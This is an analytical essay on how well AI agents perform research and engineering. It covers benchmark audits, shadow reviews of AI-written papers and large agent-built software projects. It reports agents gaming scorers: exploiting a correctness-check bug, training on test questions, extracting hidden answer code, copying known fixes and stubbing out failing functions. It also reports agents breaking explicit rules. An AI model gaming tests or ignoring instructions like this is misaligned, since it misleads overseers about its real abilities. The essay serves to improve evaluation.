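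These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is hard to estimate. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on the six records in the interviews. Counting these hours would roughly double the cost of his improvements and make the agents look better by comparison.

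The agents may have spent more than necessary. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills, and METR thinks that giving each agent constant access to 32 GPUs encouraged waste. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would raise the largest speedup the agents found.

Running a second agent once the first is no longer worth the money may not help. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. If agents can reach only the low branches, the first agent takes most of the apples within reach and a second finds few left, while people can still reach the higher ones. Best-of-N would have the same problem, since all N agents would pick from the same branches. Recursive's system did find a further 2.8% on a later version of the contest code, worth about $7,000 of human labour at METR's rate, but it's impossible to tell whether this saved money without knowing the cost of the search.

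### A group of agents on an alignment problem

Few tests have compared a group of agents with people. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' eight agents placed ahead of about 83% of human entrants, on average, in past Kaggle competitions. A second test was on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. Alignment researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

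The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0% if the strong model is no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap and that the best human result was 23%. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. Each agent cost about $22 an hour.

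The organisers gave nine agents different and deliberately vague directions, such as combining weak-to-strong training with methods that need no labels. Agents with these directions explored 11 families of methods, while agents without them converged on a few ideas, much as Wang and colleagues' teams copied one another's answers.

The human result is a weak baseline because it came from tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. It doesn't show what people would have achieved with the same freedom and number of experiments. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked, and some exploited flaws in the scoring. The experiment is good evidence that a group of agents can search an area of research productively when its results are scored, but the gap between 97% and 23% overstates the agents' lead over human researchers.

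### When the score is a poor guide

In the Vals project, an agent had to improve an AI judge of web apps so that its grades would match people's. The judge ran on a fixed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the agent worked on the instructions, tools and procedures around it. People don't always agree on how to grade a web app, so such a judge can only be scored against human opinion. While working, the agent saw only a total score on 12 apps. Vals then tested the finished judge on 24 other apps, with 205 separate grades.

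The best agent, GPT-6 Sol, reached 81.5% agreement, well below the 93.6% between two people. Stronger models often did worse than older ones. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.3%, while Opus 4.5 scored 78.4%. With 205 grades, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the top agents is uncertain. But GPT-6 Astra's 67.8% is too low for chance to explain. It chose a judge that read the apps' source code. That judge had done better on the 12 development apps but did badly on new ones.

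Qwen 3.8 Max found that identical judges sometimes received quite different scores, and it began submitting unchanged copies alongside its new versions. The copies showed how much of any difference was noise, and the agent rejected several apparent improvements as a result. This was good experimental practice, but it only helped the agent rule out failed ideas, not find better ones, and its final judge reached only 72.9%.

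### Research questions without a scorer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further by evaluating an agent without a score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave the agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper is unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

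The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first paper's research question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second's was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data behind a model's predictions, for TabPFN, a type of general-purpose model that works on tables. Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU time and full access to the web. One main agent did the work and could delegate parts of it to subagents.

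The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the writing dense, and the conclusions too strong. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that the model contained no useful signal.

Yet the agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments, obtained outside reviews by email and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how this part would go expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers thought the literature reviews were good and the first hypotheses resembled their own. They were also interested in the persona run's minor finding that training a model on only the style of harmful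 answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

#### Where the runs went wrong

The agents' logs show that their main failure was giving up on ambitious ideas early on. Each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on small or artificial data, dropped it when the test failed, and did the same with less ambitious ideas until it was left with the weakest. A small experiment that finds no effect may be too small to detect one, and a researcher who believed in the idea would have tried a larger test before dropping it. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5, and the TabPFN agent committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of schedule.

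Lack of money did not limit the two agents, which spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to use what remained. Both agents reported that they had finished before the original deadline, although their own reviewer still rated their papers a weak reject. The researchers gave them another 24 hours.

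That reviewer was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later considered most serious, including the hand-picked examples in the persona paper. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agent gave all the complaints similar weight. The agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running better experiments. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents put too much weight on the most lenient one.

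Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI reviewer that can recognise bad research could in principle provide the scores used to train better researchers. They point out that they can't test this with two bad papers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both.

The agents also broke simple rules. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15. In the same run, the agent ignored an instruction to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, although the set-up allowed a subagent to waive this minimum.

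### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The verdicts on two papers alone can't distinguish agents that never succeed from agents that succeed 30% of the time. That was the median estimate when 12 collaborators were asked, before the experiment, how likely an agent's paper was to earn at least a weak accept. If it were the true rate for each paper, both would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and rely more on the logs, which show the same mistakes in all five of their runs, including two early trials.

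The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-authored the shadow study, so they had some stake in its outcome. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were plainly bad, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that outside experts can judge. The agents' own AI reviewers also recommended rejection, and the excess pages don't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

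In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. They sought collaborators with other views, collected predictions in advance, and are interested in adding people who disagree with them to the core team of future studies. A reader of the essay objected that managing time, money and criticism may depend more on the software around the model than on the model. The main runs used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenClaw, but a program designed for research might still do better.

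The study also lacks a human control, since nobody gave a researcher the same question, six days and $3,000. The original authors had worked for months. Many good researchers might also have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, but they would probably have used the time differently. The strongest evidence against the agents is that the agents stopped exploring after a few hours with most of their money unspent.

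Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demand more originality than much of the work inside AI companies. For work inside these companies, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a known score. They plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

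## Audits of whether the scores can be trusted

Apart from the two NeurIPS papers, almost every result so far depends on a score, and scores can mislead in three ways. An agent may game the scorer, raising its score without doing the task. The scorer may fail correct solutions or pass incorrect ones, even when the agent is honest. And when a search picks the best of many noisy scores, the winning score is usually too high, because the search favors lucky results as well as good ones.

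### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and improved them by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders who tried them soon found otherwise. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown.

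Sakana had admitted the problem by 24 February. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. An evolutionary search can find such exploits without any intention to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores highest, and a kernel that skips the work can easily be faster than one that does it.

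Sakana repaired its scorer and revised its paper. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It also gives examples of kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times that had passed the checks in KernelBench, the most widely used kernel benchmark.

The original archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful to other researchers, but they can't rely on its scores without checking them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems, for each of which the researchers reviewed the code of the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

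### Corrections to KernelBench

KernelBench tests whether a model can write kernels that are faster than PyTorch on 250 problems, and several groups have found faults in it. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) removed or changed the weaker tasks and added 14 harder, more realistic ones. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, identified a bug that let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output, because correct values from the reference program were still in memory. The researchers fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference program.

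KernelBench's developers found that dozens of problems took only microseconds on an H100, so the time needed to start a kernel hid most of the difference between good and poor kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* made these problems larger and added an automatic check for suspicious results.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the most thorough correction, changing both the baseline and the correctness tests used in scoring. It tested seven models, each with five attempts at every problem and no chance to revise.

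KernelBench's PyTorch baseline was too slow. Recent NVIDIA chips have special units for multiplying matrices, but KernelBench ran PyTorch with a setting that prevented it from using them for ordinary 32-bit numbers. A model could therefore appear to beat PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's standard library with the units switched on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues switched the units on for PyTorch as well.

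The correctness tests had used only small positive numbers, so the researchers added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative ones. A GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, failed these tests. The kernel simply returned its input, which is the right answer when every number is positive, and was credited with a 374-fold speedup.

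With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch to 0.88, though it was still the best of the seven models. The original baseline had inflated the scores more than gaming had. On problems that chain several operations together, the fairer baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline then cut it to 0.90.

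In BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the special units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on the chained operations. The corrected scores therefore don't mean that models can't beat PyTorch. An agent that can test and revise its kernels should do even better.

After the corrections, 453 kernels from the seven models still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two language models read each kernel's code. Both flagged the same six kernels, and manual review cleared two of them, leaving four that gamed the tests, or less than 1% of the total. This count excludes any exploit that either model missed.

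### Gaming in training tasks

Agents that train models have also gamed their scores. For example, Recursive removed what it called minor reward hacks from the autoresearch community's recipe before comparing that recipe with its own.

PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on the test questions or to submit a different model from the one supplied. A language model checks each run's code and data for violations, and a flagged run receives the score of the untrained base model. In the newer batch, Rank and colleagues counted 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, received 12 of them in 84 runs.

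Some agents loaded the test questions as training data, and others copied them into data labelled as synthetic. Kimi K2.5 submitted a developer's official model after its own training attempts failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its context by then.

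Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, but their evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and was never flagged. Some of the flagged conduct is also close to normal practice, such as studying which test questions a model gets wrong and writing training examples that target those weaknesses.

The audit also casts some doubt on the benchmark's best-known result, GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 89% on function calling. The public dataset for this test includes a part labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and the agent used that part in runs with three of the four base models. The label may have misled the agent. The 89% run presumably passed the AI judge's check, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

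### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a score once they know that an agent cheated. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
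|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

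Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures assumes it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them assumes the remaining attempts are representative, and it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the model's lowest estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6's. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.

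METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. METR, an outside evaluator, had to rely partly on the developer's figures because its own measurement had failed. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

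### Two coding benchmarks with faulty tests

Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. An agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

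The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a function with a particular name, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the other problems are sound, an agent that relies only on the descriptions should score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests probably accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

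An agent can pass a faulty test if it already knows the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to the software's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so it had probably seen those problems during training.

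OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

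If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that are too lenient, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, agents may have looked up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

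According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The retrieved fixes account for about 55 of the original 87 points, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14. The model could therefore have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. If the cheating on METR's tasks was similar, counting all of it as failure understates what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. But METR's tasks are different, and some take people much longer.

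Faulty tests may also encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes a benchmark of programming problems, including nine ambiguous ones whose tests contradict the description or accept only one of several valid answers. Agents gamed these nine much more often than the rest. An honest solution usually fails such tests, so an agent that keeps trying to raise its score has few options besides gaming them.

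### The winner's luck

A search can overstate its best result even if the scorer is sound and every agent is honest. Suppose 100 kernels are equally fast and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%. The highest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 2.5% faster than it is. For comparison, AVO's largest lead over NVIDIA's cuDNN on standard attention was 3.5%.

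In practice, candidates also differ in quality. Let their true speeds have standard deviation τ and the measurement errors σ. The measured speeds then have standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), and the winner of N candidates appears to beat the average by

a√(τ² + σ²),

where a is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. On average, the real part of this lead is the fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are both 1%, the best of 100 candidates appears to be 3.5% ahead but is really only about 1.8% ahead.

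The problem gets worse as a search approaches its limit and the candidates become more alike. If τ falls to 0.2% while σ stays at 1%, only about 4% of the winner's apparent lead is real. Late improvements to a kernel or a training recipe therefore need more careful measurement than early ones.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined this kind of error in Kaggle competitions. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents' results got worse during long searches and blamed overfitting to the data used for scoring. In those systems, agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores, so a weak program could win because its test data was easy. Sometimes a bug produced a perfect score, which no later program could beat.

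Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the test data in advance, hid the answers and ran the scoring themselves. They report that this added 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours. They also compared choosing the final program using the data that had guided the search with choosing it using data the search had not used. The results were nearly the same, which is good evidence against overfitting.

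They conclude that noise caused the decline. But the new procedure also prevented agents from misreporting their scores and protected the search from bugs in the agents' scoring code, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing noise.

### Why more agents make this worse

More agents produce more candidates, and the more candidates there are, the more luck inflates the best score. If the candidates are equally good and each score has a random error of 1%, the winner's score is too high by about 1.5% for 10 candidates, 2.5% for 100 and 3.2% for 1,000. This inflation grows slowly, but the true gains from extra candidates also shrink as a search nears its limit.

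Gaming increases much faster with the number of candidates. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the scorer, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among 100 candidates and 63% among 1,000. A fake speedup of 374 times will beat every legitimate kernel, so best-of-N is almost certain to select it. An exploit that barely affects the average score can therefore determine the final result.

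Sharing results among agents spreads scoring errors. If a team's notes list a lucky or gamed result as the best so far, other agents will build on it, and a better program may look like a failure. Agents that resubmit copies of one program also give it several chances at a high score if the scorer is noisy. Dividing the agents into separate teams slows the spread of bad results, but doesn't help if the same flawed scorer is used to pick the winning team.

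### Remedies and their costs

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to fit its work to the scorer, but they use up data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of their training examples. Hidden tests also become less secret with use, because the agent can learn something about them from each score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that agents given repeated feedback could adjust to the study's hidden tests without fixing the underlying fault, and that future models might anticipate the four fixed types of input.

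Researchers can also use hidden tests to measure gaming. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents saw only a score that was easy to compute, while the researchers also scored them on a hidden set of realistic tasks. An agent whose visible score rises while its hidden score stays flat is probably gaming the visible test.

When the answer is already public, evaluators also have to restrict what the agent can look up. Cursor removed the project history and limited web access for this reason. But these restrictions may also block documentation that a working programmer would use, making the test less realistic.

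**Repeated runs** reduce the effect of luck on a score, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Cutting an error of 1% to 0.25% takes 16 runs per candidate, or 1,600 for 100 candidates. Measuring every candidate once and then running only the best ten another 16 times each takes only 260. The researchers should then ignore the original scores of those ten, because they were selected partly by luck. After the winner is chosen, a new set of runs on it alone gives an unbiased score.

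The 160 repeats would occupy one GPU for about 13 hours if each training run took five minutes, and for more than six years if each took two weeks. Researchers who train large models can usually repeat only a few runs, so they are less able to tell a small improvement from luck.

**Fresh runs on the target hardware** catch errors in the agent's own measurements. Chen, Peng and colleagues used such runs for the JustGoal kernels and cleared the chip's cache before each measurement. These runs take scarce chips and engineers' time, and they help only if the new check is better than the old one. The company Wafer describes a kernel with an apparent speedup of 104 times that passed when the scorer ran it only once. A memory error made the kernel's outputs vary, which the scorer caught by running it more than once and comparing the outputs.

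**Human review** can find faults that no existing test covers, but it is expensive and people miss things. The SWE-bench Pro review took about 1,430 individual assessments. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and many faulty tests still got through. AI reviewers cost less. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, people agreed with the AI-assisted review on the type of fault in 74% of cases, but people found lenient tests more than twice as often as the AI-assisted review did.

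*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes that benchmark developers usually repair a scorer only after someone has found an exploit, and that the same kinds of exploit then turn up in other tasks. It proposes having agents attack and repair a scorer before anyone relies on its results. This adds to the cost of building a benchmark, and the attacking agents may still miss some flaws.

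**Formal proof** gives the strongest assurance and makes repeated runs unnecessary. The remaining risk is that the statement was badly translated into formal language. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who overlooks this rule could write a statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one, or false when the intended one is true. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

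The same problem arises in proofs about programs. A proof that a kernel matches its reference for exact real numbers doesn't cover rounding errors on a real chip or show that the kernel is fast. An expert therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions. This usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof, but the proof assistant can't do it.

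## Case reports of large projects

Teams that succeed in a large project with AI agents often publish an account of it. Such a case report can show that something is possible, since one working program or correct proof is enough. But teams rarely write up their failures, so the report can't show how often the method works. A method that succeeds once in twenty attempts can produce the same report as one that succeeds every time. The report also can't show what the project would have cost without AI, because hardly anyone pays to have the same work done both ways.

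### The port of Bun

Bun is a program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

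As in other ports, the new version of Bun had to match the behavior of the old one. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in, and they make over a million individual checks.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out pieces of work to many agents. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The port then went through these steps:

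1. Rules. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table.
2. Trial. Agents translated three files before attempting all 1,448.
3. Translation. Two minutes into the full run, agents were undoing one another's work with Git commands. Sumner banned those commands and split the work between four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about two days for this step. None of the code worked yet.
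4. Compilation. The agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors. Some of them replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which removed the errors but not the problem. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours this stopped.
5. Basic commands. The agents got the program to start, then repaired its commands one by one.
6. Tests. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and Windows was the last system to pass.

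The reviewers caught bugs that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the new code gave a library memory to release later, but Rust released it immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been released and then released it again. One test failed because of an improvement. It gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which was supposed to cause an error, but the Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully.

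The tests missed at least 19 faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs one kind of internal check in every version of the program, while Rust leaves it out of the version users receive. One of these checks also did necessary work, so a feature worked for developers but failed for users. In another case, a placeholder number in the new code cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

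Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He read much of the Rust alongside the Zig, and he confirmed that the tests were really running before he merged the Rust version. He had worked on Bun since 2021, and an engineer who knew it less well might have missed the same problems.

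There is some outside evidence that the port works. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released program. Sumner reports that the new Bun is 2% to 5% faster.

The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. But he adds that Bun would never have spent a year on the project and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The agents therefore made it worthwhile to do a project that had been too expensive, rather than saving Bun three years of salaries.

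### A compiler and a browser

Two other reports from early 2026 describe agents writing large programs from scratch.

| Project | What the agents could check against | Agents at once | Time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Rust | The old program and its tests | About 64 | 11 days | Passes every test; in daily use |
| C compiler | Compiler test suites and an existing compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Passes 99% of most test suites |
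| Web browser | Not stated | Hundreds | About a week | Over 1 million lines of code |

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust, without internet access, for just under $20,000. The agents had no manager, so each one claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared code, and Git rejected any second claim on the same task.

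This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. Then the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, and all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

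The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for part of the start-up code. The agents' version of that part was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed. He concluded that software design matters more when AI automates the writing of code.

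Carlini's report is more informative than most because he had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These comparisons suggest that the models improved quickly, although Carlini's test program may have improved too.

Cursor tried a similar flat team on large projects and gave it up. Its engineer Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, and that 20 of them did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to it. A faster way of sharing the file removed the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out, which solved most of these problems.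 Carlini's agents may have managed without planners because they could see from a failing test what to do next.

With this new arrangement, Cursor's agents wrote a web browser. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that they ran for a week without human intervention. Willison has tried the browser, so it does run, but Lin gives no test results for it. A score on one of the public test suites for browsers would have been much more useful than a line count, because a million lines of code can still be poor code.

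### Why agents do so well on these projects

Ryan Greenblatt tries to explain such successes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research essay from spring 2026. He argues that agents are much better at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than at other work. He estimates that their time horizon at a 50% success rate is about 20 times longer on these tasks than on METR's, though he had expected it to be only 4 times longer. As of March, he tentatively put the horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years of human work, if the agents' budget is about what a person would cost. He thinks it is far shorter at a 90% success rate.

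This is because an agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until the tests pass. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Greenblatt suspects that easy checks matter more while the agent works than in training. He sees a large gap between tasks that an agent can check for itself and tasks that only its developers can check, and a smaller gap between tasks that only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

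In his own experiments, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that he thinks would take a person 3 to 30 years each, although the code was of low quality. On an AI research task where the starting point was already well optimised, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

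The evidence for the factor of 20 is weaker than the evidence for the general pattern. Greenblatt doesn't name his two software projects, so others can't judge the results. Much of his other evidence is successes such as Carlini's compiler, and a handful of successes can't establish a 50% success rate.

These tasks also tend to be easy to divide among workers who each understand only a small part, which could explain much of the agents' success. Carlini's trouble with Linux supports this explanation. The result was easy to check, since Linux either ran or didn't, but 16 agents did no better than one until GCC let them work on separate bugs. GCC also made each check more informative, though, so the example doesn't fully separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of checking it.

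Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of today's AI research both requires few new ideas and can be checked with limited resources. The closest examples are internal tools, efficient versions of already specified designs, and tests of different prompts. He expects that agents excellent at only this work would speed up an AI company moderately, until something else limited its progress.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

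Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of this argument, because they usually do need new ideas. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the most famous. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The viscosity term smooths out the motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

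OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a shrinking, stretching vortex that spins faster and faster, while its total energy stays finite. Any flow of constant density satisfies the Navier–Stokes equation if the outside force f is set equal to whatever the other terms leave over, but when the flow's speed becomes infinite, that force would normally become infinite too. The difficult part for the agents was to find a flow in which the other terms grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute's wording of the problem allows such a force, so a correct proof would settle the prize problem, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down in this way without an outside force.

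The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two of Clay's problems. OpenAI divided agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, and gave different groups different versions of every open Clay problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a question about fluids without viscosity that is similar to the Navier–Stokes problem, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the new result. They later gave every group the best ideas from the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

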